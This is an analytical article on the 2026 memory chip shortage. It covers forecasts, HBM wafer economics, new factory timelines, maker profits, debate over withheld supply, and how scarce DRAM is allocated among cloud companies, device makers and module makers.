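In November, TrendForce forecast that DRAM revenue would rise 69% to $1.15 trillion in 2027 and NAND revenue would rise 29% to $419 billion (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). These forecasts imply total revenue of about $1 trillion in 2026. If the large cloud companies spend $850 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about double what they spent in 2025, and 47% of that goes to memory, they would spend about $400 billion on memory, or 40% of the world total.

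Smaller cloud companies, AI developers and other firms with their own data centers also buy memory, so a total of 50% by revenue is quite plausible. A total of 70% would require those buyers to spend another $300 billion, three-quarters as much as the largest cloud companies, which seems high. The result depends on the assumed $850 billion and compares an August budget estimate with November revenue forecasts.

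On the same assumption, the large cloud companies' share would rise to about 55% in 2027, because TrendForce expected their capital spending to grow by half and more of it to go to memory. The 55% estimate may be too high, since TrendForce cut its forecasts for memory revenue in November.

### OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK hynix

On October 1, 2025, OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK hynix would supply memory for Stargate, its program to build data centers. The two companies signed letters of intent, and OpenAI gave a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. By estimates at the time, that was about 40% of the world's DRAM capacity.

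A letter of intent normally describes a buyer's plans without committing it to pay for a fixed amount, and the 900,000 wafers were a goal for future production with no firm date. Many people nevertheless took the announcement to mean that OpenAI had bought 40% of the world's memory. A PC maker that read the announcement that October still had good reason to secure its own supply quickly, and this may have added to the price rises of the following months.

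A year later, OpenAI was still seeking closer ties with Samsung. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that it was "quite terrible" that personal computers hold much of the scarce DRAM supply. Two days later, he met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, South Korea, but neither company reported a supply deal, according to TechRadar. After a backlash, Altman said his podcast remarks had been taken out of context and wrote on X, "I want you to have so much RAM".

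It is hard to tell how much memory has reached OpenAI as a result of the 2025 letters. Much of the memory OpenAI uses is in its cloud providers' servers, and the HBM comes attached to GPUs from Nvidia or another chip company. Samsung and SK hynix would record those sales under other customers' names, so OpenAI could be using a great deal of their memory without having signed a large supply contract itself.

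### Duplicate orders and stockpiles

A company that needs 100 memory modules and expects to receive only half of what it orders may order 200, or ask two suppliers for 100 each. Sellers then see twice the real demand. If supply improves, the company cancels the extra orders. A company that stockpiles instead takes delivery of the extra modules and keeps them. It can use them later and order less, even if it uses as much memory as before.

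There is good evidence of stockpiling. In September 2026, buyers of server memory were "aggressively accumulating inventory", according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). They did not want a shortage of one part to leave servers unfinished. Module makers have also stockpiled memory, on a smaller scale. Taiwan's Apacer built up $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure supply, according to *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%* (Uko, 2026).

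Buyers had also reserved supply far in advance. *2027全年記憶體產能提前售罄 買家「祕而不宣」只怕買不夠* (DIGITIMES, 2026) cites industry sources as saying that the three largest makers had sold all their 2027 DRAM and HBM capacity by August. SK hynix said in October that it had effectively sold its DRAM and HBM output through 2029, but 권 notes in a later article that this includes deals still under negotiation. Some of those deals could be duplicates, because customers may also be negotiating with Samsung to meet the same need.

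Unfilled contracts and spot market purchases can reflect the same demand. Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said in November that suppliers were delivering less than the company's contracts called for, so it was buying on the spot market at prices 30 to 50% higher, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026). Team Group needed that memory, but adding its unfilled contracts to its spot purchases would count some of the same demand twice.

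In the fourth quarter of 2026, Chinese cloud companies reportedly began to cut their memory orders for 2027 because they could not get enough GPUs and already held a lot of memory. Some reduced server DRAM orders not covered by long-term agreements, and North American cloud companies quickly took that supply. For enterprise SSDs, the Chinese cuts were larger than the additional North American orders, and TrendForce now expects NAND prices to fall in 2027.

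So at least some of the demand for SSDs depended on buyers who already had large stocks. The DRAM result suggests other buyers still wanted more than they could get. It does not show whether the North American companies installed the modules in servers or stored them in warehouses.

To find out whether cloud companies are stockpiling memory, analysts would need to compare the memory these companies buy with the servers they switch on. If memory purchases grew faster than the number of processors, after allowing for more memory in each server, the excess would probably be going into stockpiles. In its server report, TrendForce expects memory supply to keep growing more slowly than CPU supply. That limits how much surplus the industry as a whole can build up, though individual companies can still hold large stocks.

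Construction delays could create unplanned stockpiles of memory, because companies have to store the memory they have bought for a data center if the building or its power supply is late. Elon Musk warned on November 21 that such delays could leave AI companies needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital, the money tied up in running a business. If the delays last, those companies will need less new memory until they have used what they own.

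## Why memory makers are not producing enough

DRAM makers shipped only about 4% more bits in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, although customers would have bought far more. SK hynix told investors in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The makers' production lines are full, HBM takes up a growing share of them, and new factories take years to build.

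### Why HBM needs more wafers

An HBM stack usually has eight or twelve DRAM chips on top of a base chip, which communicates with the processor. Thousands of copper connections run vertically through each DRAM chip. These connections and the extra circuits needed to move so much data at once take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. An HBM chip is therefore larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, and fewer fit on a wafer.

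Makers also lose chips during stacking. They grind the wafers thin, cut out the chips and bond them on top of one another, and one bad connection can ruin the whole stack. If each chip has a 99% chance of getting through these steps without a defect, about 92% of eight-chip stacks will be good, but only 89% of twelve-chip stacks.

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same manufacturing process. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4. The Commercial Times estimate of AI's share of DRAM capacity used a ratio of four. The table applies Micron's ratio to a factory that processes 100 wafers, each of which yields one unit of conventional DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM.

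| Wafers used for HBM | Conventional DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| 20 | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 80 |

Moving the first 10 of every 100 wafers to HBM cuts conventional output by 10% and total bits by almost 7%. Samsung expects HBM to take up nearly 30% of its DRAM capacity in 2027, according to a September headline linked in *三星发布初步业绩* (鲍, 2026). If the share had been 20% before, the increase would cut Samsung's conventional output by an eighth, unless it added wafers or got more bits from each one.

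The ratio will probably keep rising. Samsung says the next two generations, HBM4E and HBM5, need larger chips and more steps to lay down metal wiring (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*).

Some HBM customers, reportedly including Nvidia, have responded to the shortage by switching from twelve-chip stacks to eight-chip stacks. With this change, 96 DRAM chips make twelve stacks instead of eight, which can supply more AI processors, though each stack holds a third less memory. This does not help buyers of conventional DRAM, because the HBM chips still use as many wafers. The switch also requires more base chips and assembly work, as SK hynix pointed out on its October call.

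### Why conventional DRAM became more profitable

HBM was at first more profitable than DDR5 because AI chip companies paid much more per gigabit than PC makers did, which more than made up for the extra wafers HBM needed. HBM accounted for 30% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024, and the company expected 40% in the next quarter, according to a company statement carried by TechPowerUp.

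Then the price of conventional DRAM rose several times over. Suppose a wafer yields 900 good 16-gigabit DDR5 chips. They would have sold for $7,830 at the October 2025 contract price of $8.70 each, and for $43,200 at the September 2026 price of $48. The same wafer would yield a third as many bits of HBM, or 4,800 gigabits. At $4 per gigabit, the price Counterpoint's MS Hwang expected HBM4 to approach, those would sell for $19,200, less than half as much as the DDR5 chips at the September 2026 price.

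To earn as much per wafer as DDR5, HBM had to sell for about $1.63 per gigabit in October 2025 and $9 in September 2026. The $9 figure exaggerates DDR5's advantage, because many large buyers pay less than the contract price of a PC chip. But even at $1.90 per gigabit, the average for all DRAM, a wafer of DDR5 would bring in about $27,000, more than a wafer of HBM, which also costs more to assemble.

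The makers' results fit this calculation. Samsung's profit for the first quarter of 2026 was well above analysts' forecasts even though its HBM business was weak, according to Rupani (2026), in *Samsung postQ snapshot*. SK hynix shipped over 40% more server DDR5 in the third quarter than in the second, which did much to raise its total DRAM shipments. Old chips became valuable too, with the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip doubling in price from $13 in March to $26 in September, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 엔비디아도 넘은 '영업익 100조'...2028년에도 좋다[종합]*.

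Even so, the makers kept making HBM. The analyst Douglas Kim estimated that Samsung's HBM bit shipments rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, while other analysts expected its conventional DRAM shipments to be roughly flat. Makers agree HBM prices with their main customers about a year ahead, so these prices rise late in a boom. SK hynix has now settled its 2027 HBM prices and expects the profitability gap between HBM and conventional DRAM to narrow considerably. A maker that abandoned HBM for a year of high DDR5 prices would also risk losing its place in Nvidia's next products.

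So high prices for conventional DRAM gave the makers a reason to slow the move to HBM, but not to reverse it.

### Why new factories take years

A memory factory needs a site with a very large supply of power and water. Builders put up the structure and then the cleanroom, where filters keep out dust that would ruin the chips. The owner then installs hundreds of machines, many ordered long in advance, and adjusts them until most of the chips work. Customers have to test the chips before buying them in quantity. The first memory reaches buyers months after the first wafer enters the line.

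SK hynix decided in April 2024 to make DRAM at M15X, a new factory on its existing site in Cheongju, South Korea. It plans to reach full capacity there by the end of 2026, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). That is more than two and a half years after the decision. Building on a new site can take much longer. SK hynix chose Yongin, near Seoul, in 2019, but disputes over permits, water and power helped delay construction of the first factory until 2025.

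The next table lists the main DRAM projects. The SK hynix dates are from October 2026. Samsung announced its date in November 2025, and Micron announced its dates in December 2025.

| Project | Location | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X | Cheongju, South Korea | End of 2026 | Full capacity, mainly for HBM4 |
| SK hynix Yongin, first factory | Yongin, South Korea | 2027 | Start of production |
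| Micron Idaho, first factory | Boise, United States | Mid-2027 | First wafers |
| Samsung P5 | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | 2028 | Start of operation |
| Micron Idaho, second factory | Boise, United States | End of 2028 | Start of operation |
| Micron New York, first factory | Clay, United States | 2030 or later | First supply |

Only the M15X date refers to full production. A factory that starts its first wafers in mid-2027 will add little memory before 2028, and filling it with machines may take another year or more. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers in Idaho in the second half of 2027, so its later plan brought the date forward by a few months at most.

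Buying a finished building saves some of this time. In January 2026 Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a factory site in Taiwan, including its cleanroom, from PSMC for $1.8 billion. Micron still did not expect much DRAM from the site until the second half of 2027, because it had to install its own machines.

Two well-known American projects will not increase DRAM wafer production. Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, will make processors and other logic chips for outside customers, and SK hynix's plant in Indiana will assemble HBM from chips made elsewhere.

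### What existing factories can add sooner

Upgrading an existing factory to a newer process adds memory sooner than building a new factory. SK hynix is moving production to 1c, its newest DRAM process. In the summer of 2025, Micron equipped its factory in Japan with a machine that prints very fine circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, so that the factory could also make the company's newest DRAM.

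These upgrades reduce output before they raise it. Suppose a maker converts a fifth of its lines to a process that yields 30% more bits per wafer, and the conversion stops those lines for two months. In the first year, the maker loses 3.3% of its normal output during the stoppage and gains 5% over the other ten months, for a net gain of 1.7%. In the second year, its output is 6% above normal.

SK hynix expects its DRAM bit shipments to grow by around 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. That growth comes from the 1c process and additional HBM4 from M15X, but the company has not said how much each contributes. It also plans to make more than half of its Korean NAND on its 321-layer process by the end of the quarter, but expects NAND shipments to grow by only about 5%.

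Samsung forecasts that its DRAM shipments will grow by roughly 15 to 20% in the quarter, according to 东方财富网's *三星电子财报会实录* (2026), a transcript of its results call. That is a large increase for a single quarter, but makers cannot repeat it indefinitely by upgrading old lines. SK hynix told investors that moving to finer processes adds fewer extra bits than it used to.

### The makers' profits

Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won ($80.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Samsung keeps shattering profit records as AI boom lifts chip demand* (2026). By comparison, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, earned $63.7 billion in its most recently reported quarter. Nearly all of Samsung's profit came from its chip division, which includes a loss-making business in non-memory chips as well as its memory business.

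| Company | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, whole company | 195.3 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won | 55% |
| Samsung, chip division | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won | 72% |
| SK hynix | 104.6 trillion won | 83.3 trillion won | 80% |
| Micron, forecast for June to August | $50 billion | about $41 billion | about 82% |

SK hynix's third-quarter operating profit was about $62.8 billion (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its revenue was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, and its operating profit was 7.3 times as high. Net profit was much lower, at 39.8 trillion won, mainly because the company's investments lost value and the won strengthened. The Micron row uses the forecasts Micron published with its previous quarter's results, because its financial year runs on a different calendar.

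Profits grew faster than revenue because higher prices add almost nothing to the cost of making a chip. SK hynix's revenue rose by about 25 trillion won between the second and third quarters, and roughly nine-tenths of that increase, about 23 trillion won, became operating profit. Its average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties while the number of bits it shipped rose by about 10%.

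With margins like these, a maker profits greatly from each extra chip it sells at current prices, but its total profit falls if the extra chips push prices down far enough. In the third quarter, a maker with an 80% margin would have earned slightly less by selling 10% more bits at a 10% lower price. This is why customers suspect the makers of keeping supply short.

### Do the makers hold back supply?

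Several industry observers say the shortage is partly deliberate. *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by Soo Kyoum Kim, a memory analyst at the market research firm IDC, describes "deliberate capacity discipline" among the major makers and calls supply "more controlled than constrained". Burke and colleagues argue that the makers are trying to end the memory cycle so that consumers never again get the low prices that used to follow a boom.

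Manufacturers "continue to restrict shipments", according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), an October DIGITIMES article. Industry sources cited in the article expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two to three quarters.

If this means total shipments, it conflicts with nearly all the other evidence. Samsung's and SK hynix's shipments both grew in the third quarter. If their fourth-quarter forecasts are right, those two companies alone would raise the industry's shipments by 13 to 15%, using their shares of revenue as a rough guide to their shares of bits shipped. 박 reports that TrendForce also expects total DRAM shipments to rise in the fourth quarter as makers add capacity and adopt newer processes.

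Han's sources could still be right about the memory that reaches some buyers. Suppose cloud companies and other priority customers take 80 out of 100 units of DRAM. If total supply grows by 4% to 104 units and those customers take 92, the supply left for everyone else falls by 40%, from 20 units to 12. Taiwanese module makers are among the remaining buyers, and the forecast that their supply could drop by more than 70% makes this reading more likely.

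Samsung's accounts also suggest that it has not kept machines idle. Its memory lines ran for 100% of their available hours from January to September 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. The same accounts show memory revenue of 336 trillion won for those nine months, compared with 104 trillion for all of 2025, and an average memory price about 270% higher. Adjusting the rise in monthly revenue for the rise in price suggests that Samsung shipped around 16% more memory per month than in 2025. This rough estimate combines DRAM with NAND, and changes in the product mix could move it by several percentage points.

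SK hynix expects the industry to supply around 25% more DRAM in 2027, about the same growth as in 2026. (If third-quarter bits were also up 25% on the year, the 369% rise in DRAM revenue would correspond to a rise of about 275% in the average price.)

The evidence on investment is less favorable to the makers. Samsung plans to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026, about 60% more than in 2025, but the business's revenue for the first nine months more than quadrupled. The chip business spent about 15% of that revenue on buildings and equipment, including those for other kinds of chips. Samsung also plans to return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than its entire investment budget of 84.4 trillion won.

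According to TrendForce, SK hynix had a rule in late 2025 of keeping investment at around 35% of sales, averaged over three years. Such a rule makes investment lag behind sales in a boom. If a company's sales were 100 in each of two years and 400 in the third, its average sales would be 200 and it would invest 70, or 17.5% of its latest sales. SK hynix says it will invest significantly more in 2027. It also plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, so a lack of money is not limiting how much it builds.

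The makers reply that spending more cannot quickly increase supply. In late 2025 Micron told investors that it was working to get the most output from its existing factories. SK hynix said in October 2026 that more investment and more factories would not increase supply proportionally, because advanced products such as HBM need more production steps. Both companies benefit if people believe this explanation, but the M15X timetable and the wafer calculation support it. A factory approved in early 2026, when prices jumped, could hardly have produced much by November.

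A fairer criticism is that the makers invested too little before the boom and have since expanded cautiously. They had good reason to be cautious after the losses of 2023, and shareholders have encouraged that caution. Fortune (2026) reported that Samsung and SK hynix shares fell sharply in late July 2026 despite record profits, partly because investors worried about the cost of the companies' expansion plans and about Chinese competition.

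Each memory maker can legally decide to limit its own supply, but an agreement among them to do so would be illegal. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. In 2018 American buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, alleging that they had jointly limited supply growth in 2016 and 2017. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 because similar behavior by the three companies was not enough to suggest an agreement. The discipline that IDC describes could equally come from an agreement or from each company separately trying to avoid another glut.

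## Who gets the limited supply

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have more orders than they can fill, so each has to decide which customers to supply and how much to sell them. The industry calls this allocation. TechRadar describes buyers "scrambling to secure allocation instead of haggling" over price.

### A shortage and a high price

Suppose a chip costs $48 and a laptop maker can afford only half as many as it wanted. The chip is expensive, but anyone who pays $48 can have it. There is a shortage in the strict sense if the laptop maker offers $48 each for 10,000 chips and the seller supplies only 6,000.

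Memory sells at several prices at once, so a chip can be short at one price and available at a higher one. Team Group cannot get all the chips its contracts call for, which is a shortage at the contract price, but it can buy the missing chips at a premium on the spot market. HBM is short in the strict sense, because SK hynix can supply less than half of what its customers want and there is almost no spot market where they could buy the rest. A household looking for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit mostly faces a high price rather than a shortage, because sellers had such kits in September at $1,300 to $1,400.

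Some large buyers doubt that conventional DRAM is short at all. Jason Chen, chairman and chief executive of the PC maker Acer, said in September that memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5 (Lee, 2026, *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*). He said that new Chinese output had left DDR4 oversupplied and that some sellers were cutting prices. The head of Phison, a Taiwanese maker of controller chips and drives, replied that Acer was the only one not suffering, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews.

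Both men have a financial interest in their claims, since a PC maker like Acer wants its suppliers to believe that chips are plentiful, and Phison earns more when buyers believe they are scarce. The price data are also inconclusive. DDR4 was the weakest product on the spot market in mid-November, as Acer's chief would expect, but its contract price had set a record in October. Perhaps PC makers that buy from Chinese suppliers see plenty of DDR4, while those that avoid them see very little.

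### Why makers ration by customer

Memory makers have raised prices several times over, and demand has fallen in places. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments were down about 20% in the third quarter. The makers still turn customers away, partly because prices cannot move freely enough to bring demand in line with supply. They set contract prices for a month or a quarter at a time, and many of the new long-term agreements have a price ceiling. If orders jump in the middle of a quarter, a maker has to choose among customers who are all paying an agreed price.

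Demand also responds slowly to price. A missing $48 chip can hold up a $1,000 laptop, so the laptop maker would pay far more than $48 to keep its assembly line running. When customers expect prices to keep rising, an increase can lead them to order more now.

A maker also cannot assume that every order reflects real demand. Han and Chen report in *Nanya expects memory shortage through 1H27 amid surging demand* that Nanya's customers were already overbooking in January 2026. If Nanya sold to the highest bidders, some of its chips would go to companies that had ordered the same part elsewhere or planned to resell it. By choosing its customers, it can favor those that will build products with the chips and order again.

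Makers will need those customers when the boom ends. A phone company that loses its supply may redesign its phones to use less memory, or spend a year testing and approving chips from CXMT, and it may not come back. The chairman of Winbond, a small Taiwanese maker, has warned that prices and profits should stop rising at a reasonable point, according to DIGITIMES. Winbond's own DRAM revenue grew 48.9% in the third quarter.

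A chip maker can earn more from a steady customer than from one who bids much more today. Suppose a trader offers $60 for a chip today, and the maker expects the price to fall to $20 next year and stay there for four years. Selling one chip a year at those prices brings in $140 over five years. A cloud company that commits to buying one chip a year at $40 over the same period pays $200.

### How the long-term agreements work

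Large customers have had supply agreements with memory makers for decades. The new agreements last three to five years and reserve much more of each maker's output, according to Burke and colleagues. The buyer commits to take a certain volume and the maker to supply it, often within price limits.

For example, a cloud company might reserve a million DDR5 chips a quarter for three years, with a ceiling of $40 a chip and a floor of $20. At September's contract price of $48, the ceiling would save it $8 million a quarter. If the market price later fell to $12, the floor would cost it $8 million a quarter. The company gives up the chance to pay less than $20 a chip in return for a guaranteed supply at no more than $40.

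The buyer may try to get out of the deal once the market price drops below the floor. A prepayment reduces this risk for the maker, because a company that has already paid $100 million has more to lose by walking away. The prepayment also gives the maker money to spend on machines before shipping any chips.

Buyers can also commit themselves through binding orders or share purchases. In June 2026 some large customers that wanted long-term DDR4 supply from Nanya reportedly offered non-cancellable, non-returnable orders, according to DIGITIMES's *南亞科DDR4私募大股東「底部支撐」 3Q26加劇緊缺推升合約價* (2026). Four investors that had bought Nanya shares in a private sale had also locked in some of its capacity, as had large cloud companies. Buying shares is a little like prepaying, except that the investors own part of the company and gain if memory prices rise.

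The next table shows how much supply the makers have committed. Burke and colleagues collected all the figures except SK hynix's, which comes from Herbst.

| Maker | Share under long-term agreements | What the share measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 60–70% | Total capacity | Plan; five customers signed, five more in final talks |
| SK hynix | More than half | Capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Agreed |
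| Micron | 20% of DRAM, a third of NAND | Supply | Covered by 16 agreements |
| SanDisk | 50% in 2027, 67% in 2028 | Bits of NAND | Allocated |
| Kioxia | 50% in 2028 | Volume of NAND | Target |

Burke and colleagues' summary, that makers give 50 to 70% of their output to their 5 to 16 largest customers, describes the makers' goals more than their position in September. Samsung's figure was a plan, and Micron's 16 agreements covered only a fifth of its DRAM, though Micron expected such deals to bring in about half of its revenue or more once it had completed them.

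TrendForce estimates that price ceilings cover about half of all DRAM purchases. As a rough check, weighting the table's figures for Samsung (65%), SK hynix (50%) and Micron (20%) by their shares of DRAM revenue gives about 43% of the market. This assumes that Samsung's plan is complete and that every agreement has a ceiling, and it leaves out smaller makers and one-year HBM contracts. TrendForce's estimate therefore looks plausible for 2027 but may be a little high for late 2026.

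Contract price ceilings push price increases onto other buyers. If contracts worth half of all purchases have reached their ceilings, the remaining prices have to rise 20% to lift the average by 10%. A ceiling also gives the buyer less reason to economize, because a cloud company that pays $40 for a chip worth $48 saves only $40 for each chip it does without.

The hyperscalers face price increases too, however, because they also order RDIMMs beyond their long-term agreements, as 박 reports. For those extra orders, they compete with PC makers for chips from the same production lines and can usually outbid them.

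Samsung told investors that longer contracts would make its business more stable, since past booms and slumps came from swings in demand for consumer devices. But JPMorgan, quoted by Burke and colleagues, says these contracts leave makers much less freedom to respond when phone or PC companies need more memory. In September, Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, expected the imbalance between supply and demand to worsen in 2027 as makers signed more of these deals. The agreements don't reduce the total amount of memory, but they leave less of it for companies without one to bid for.

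### What Samsung has sold for 2027

Samsung said on a results call that its HBM for 2027 is sold out and that it is negotiating long-term memory contracts with ten more customers, according to 권's summary of the call. HBM buyers are mainly companies that design AI processors, such as Nvidia.

The industry sources DIGITIMES cited in August made a broader claim, that Samsung has sold all its DRAM for 2027. But Samsung planned to keep 30 to 40% of its capacity for customers without multi-year contracts. Both can be true if those customers have reserved that share through shorter deals, or if the sources meant that requests already exceeded what Samsung could make.

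Samsung has identified the first five long-term customers only as its top five global data center customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are obvious candidates. The deals probably cover more than HBM, because Samsung gives its 60 to 70% target as a share of total capacity and cloud companies also buy RDIMMs and enterprise SSDs in bulk.

Sold-out HBM hurts PC makers only indirectly. They cannot use HBM, but Samsung can no longer easily move those production lines back to DDR5 in 2027, even if DDR5 earns more per wafer. Prices for sold-out HBM can still change, because a customer can reserve a volume for 2027 and negotiate the price each quarter.

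### Team Group's warning

On November 2, Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen (Chen Ching-wen), warned that buyers could soon find that "even money can't buy goods". He said that for now customers could still get memory by paying extra, according to TechSpot's *TeamGroup warns the memory shortage has not reached its peak yet* (2026).

Team Group does not get enough chips under its contracts. At the spot premium of 30 to 50% that Chen reported, the $48 DDR5 chip would cost $62 to $72. If the company bought 60% of its chips under contract and the rest at a 40% premium, its average cost would be 16% above the contract price.

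Accounts of the briefing disagree about when the worst will be over. Herbst and TechSpot both give the end of the second quarter of 2027, but Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point* says the shortage will get worse until the end of 2027. All three draw on BigGo Finance's report of the call, so at least one of them has misread it.

The earlier date is very probably right. Han (2026), in *Team Group expands capacity 50% for AI and industrial control*, also has the shortage peaking through the second quarter of 2027. The later date may come from confusing forecasts of the shortage's peak with forecasts of its end, which can come much later. Team Group said in August that it expected shortages through 2027 (Han, 2026, *Team Group 2Q26 profit surges more than 200-fold*), and in November Chen did not expect supply and demand to balance before the second half of 2028.

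Chen also has a financial interest in this forecast. If a module maker buys a million chips at $40 each and the price rises to $48, its inventory is worth $8 million more. Customers who believe that memory will soon be impossible to find will also order sooner and bargain less. Team Group's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sold, rose from 42.8% in the second quarter to 49.3% in the third. It could hardly have achieved that while paying spot premiums unless much of what it sold came from inventory bought earlier at lower prices, or its customers were accepting very large markups.

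Such gains have faded at other module makers. Profits at China's listed module makers rose in the first nine months of 2026, with the largest increase exceeding 300-fold, but several of the biggest companies earned much less in the third quarter than in the second (Hsiao, 2026, in *China's memory module bellwethers post record profits as 3Q26 momentum fades*). Hsiao attributes this to a shrinking windfall from selling cheaply bought stock. Transcend's third-quarter profit fell 40% from the previous quarter as it shipped less and paid more for chips (Han, 2026, in *Transcend Information’s 3Q26 profit falls 40%, 9M hits record*).

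Transcend's chairman, Peter Shu, benefits from rising prices much as Chen does, yet he expected DRAM and NAND prices to level off, so not all module makers predict what would benefit them. Chen has been consistent. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times quoted him on September 11 as saying that prices were still climbing and that "this time really is different".

Chen's account of his current supply is more credible than his forecast. It describes deliveries his company has already received or missed, and it matches Transcend's lower shipments and the reports of cuts to module makers' supply. But spot sellers were cutting their prices two weeks after he made the forecast.

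Team Group seems to expect that it will get chips again. It has bought a building in New Taipei City that will raise its production capacity by about half from the second quarter of 2027, when Chen expects the worst to end.

### The order in which buyers are served

No memory maker publishes a ranking of its customers, but the order can be inferred from who has supply agreements, who receives less than promised and who has to buy from resellers.

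| Buyer | How it usually buys | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers and AI chip companies | Long-term agreements and extra contract orders | Reserved supply, often with a price ceiling; HBM still short |
| Large phone and PC makers | Monthly or quarterly contracts, some longer deals | Supplied, but at prices they struggle to pay |
| Module makers | Contracts and the spot market | Less than their contracts call for |
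| Small device makers | Distributors and the spot market | No reserved supply |

Hyperscalers get supply first because they buy the most, can commit to buying for years and can pay more than anyone else. They still do not get everything they want. Some demand for HBM, for example, remains unmet.

Phone and PC makers are large enough to deal directly with Samsung or SK hynix, but they are much less able than cloud companies to pay high prices. A cloud company can recover the cost of memory from years of customer rent, while a phone maker has to recover it from a single sale. Even Samsung's own phone business is not fully protected, because Samsung as a whole gains nothing by selling it a chip for $20 if an outside customer would pay $48. Samsung's mobile and network business made an operating loss in the third quarter, TechRadar reports, while the company's chip division earned record profits.

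Module makers are easier to cut off because they compete to sell similar products and chipmakers can reach many of their customers directly. Module makers also ration the memory they receive. Businesses accounted for 64.6% of Team Group's sales from January to September 2026, up from 24.6% in the same months of 2025. Chen said this followed demand and was not a change of strategy.

Micron went further and closed its own consumer business. On December 3, 2025, it announced that it would stop selling memory and drives under Crucial, a brand that home users had bought for almost thirty years. It planned to keep shipping to shops until February 2026. Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer, said the exit would "improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments". Micron could sell the chips to data centers or PC makers instead, and it went on supplying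 memory for other companies' consumer devices. People upgrading a home computer lost one of the few brands owned by a chipmaker and had to rely more on module makers, just as those firms were running short.

Small companies such as Purism, an American maker of privacy-focused phones and laptops, have almost no bargaining power. Purism's Liberty Phone has 4 gigabytes of memory, so ten thousand of them would need 40 terabytes, less than the conventional DRAM in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. At the average price for the third quarter, those 40 terabytes would cost about $600,000, and Samsung took in about that much from DRAM every minute.

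A firm that needs only a few hundred chips can often find them on the spot market if it accepts the price, whereas Team Group may not find millions there. Finding the right chips is harder. Phone memory is soldered to the circuit board, so the maker has to design and test the board for particular chips. If distributors run out of those, a small firm may have to redesign the board or stop production, even if it can afford the chips.

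### Altman's remark about personal computers

Sam Altman in effect argued for this order when he said it was "quite terrible" for personal computers to hold so much of the world's scarce DRAM. A PC used for three hours a day leaves its memory idle for the other 21, while a data center can share memory among many users around the clock.

That argument applies only to chips that nobody has bought yet. OpenAI has little use for the memory in existing PCs, because many laptops have it soldered in and desktop modules do not fit servers built for RDIMMs. Even for new chips, the comparison leaves out how memory that sits idle most of the day benefits a PC owner. It is available whenever the owner wants it, works without an internet connection and costs nothing more after the purchase. Altman's company would also benefit if more of the new supply went to data centers.

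Altman later told his critics that he wanted people to have plenty of RAM. But while output is limited, each wafer used for server memory leaves one fewer for PC memory.

Burke and colleagues suspect that cloud companies gain twice from the way chips are now allocated, first by getting the chips and then by renting computers to people and businesses that can no longer afford their own. They cite Amazon's public statement that the rising cost of hardware will lead more customers to consider its cloud services. Amazon could see that opportunity without having planned the shortage, and it also pays more for memory. A small business that rents a server from Amazon instead of buying one still adds to the demand for memory in data centers, though it may need less memory in total if it shares the machine with other customers.

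## How the shortage reached AI servers and their other parts

Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro buy memory for the servers they build and sell to companies that don't design their own. They began by charging more for new orders. HPE raised its prices from November 2025 because of DRAM costs, and soon afterwards nearly all major manufacturers were planning double-digit increases for servers, according to supply chain sources in TechRadar's *The bad news continues*.

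On November 22, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the four companies were also raising prices on orders that customers had signed months earlier. As delivery approached, they asked some customers for 25%, 30% or even 45% more, according to ICTjournal's *Serveurs IA* (2026). The demands covered AI servers, memory modules and network equipment. The affected buyers included the trading firms Jane Street, Optiver and Hudson River Trading, which are building large data centers, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

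The 45% is the largest gap between an agreed price and the final bill that the newspaper's unnamed sources reported, and it is unclear how many orders it applies to. One source also estimated that, over an unstated period, market prices had risen by at least 20 to 30% for servers with Nvidia GPUs and had at least tripled for some CPU servers.

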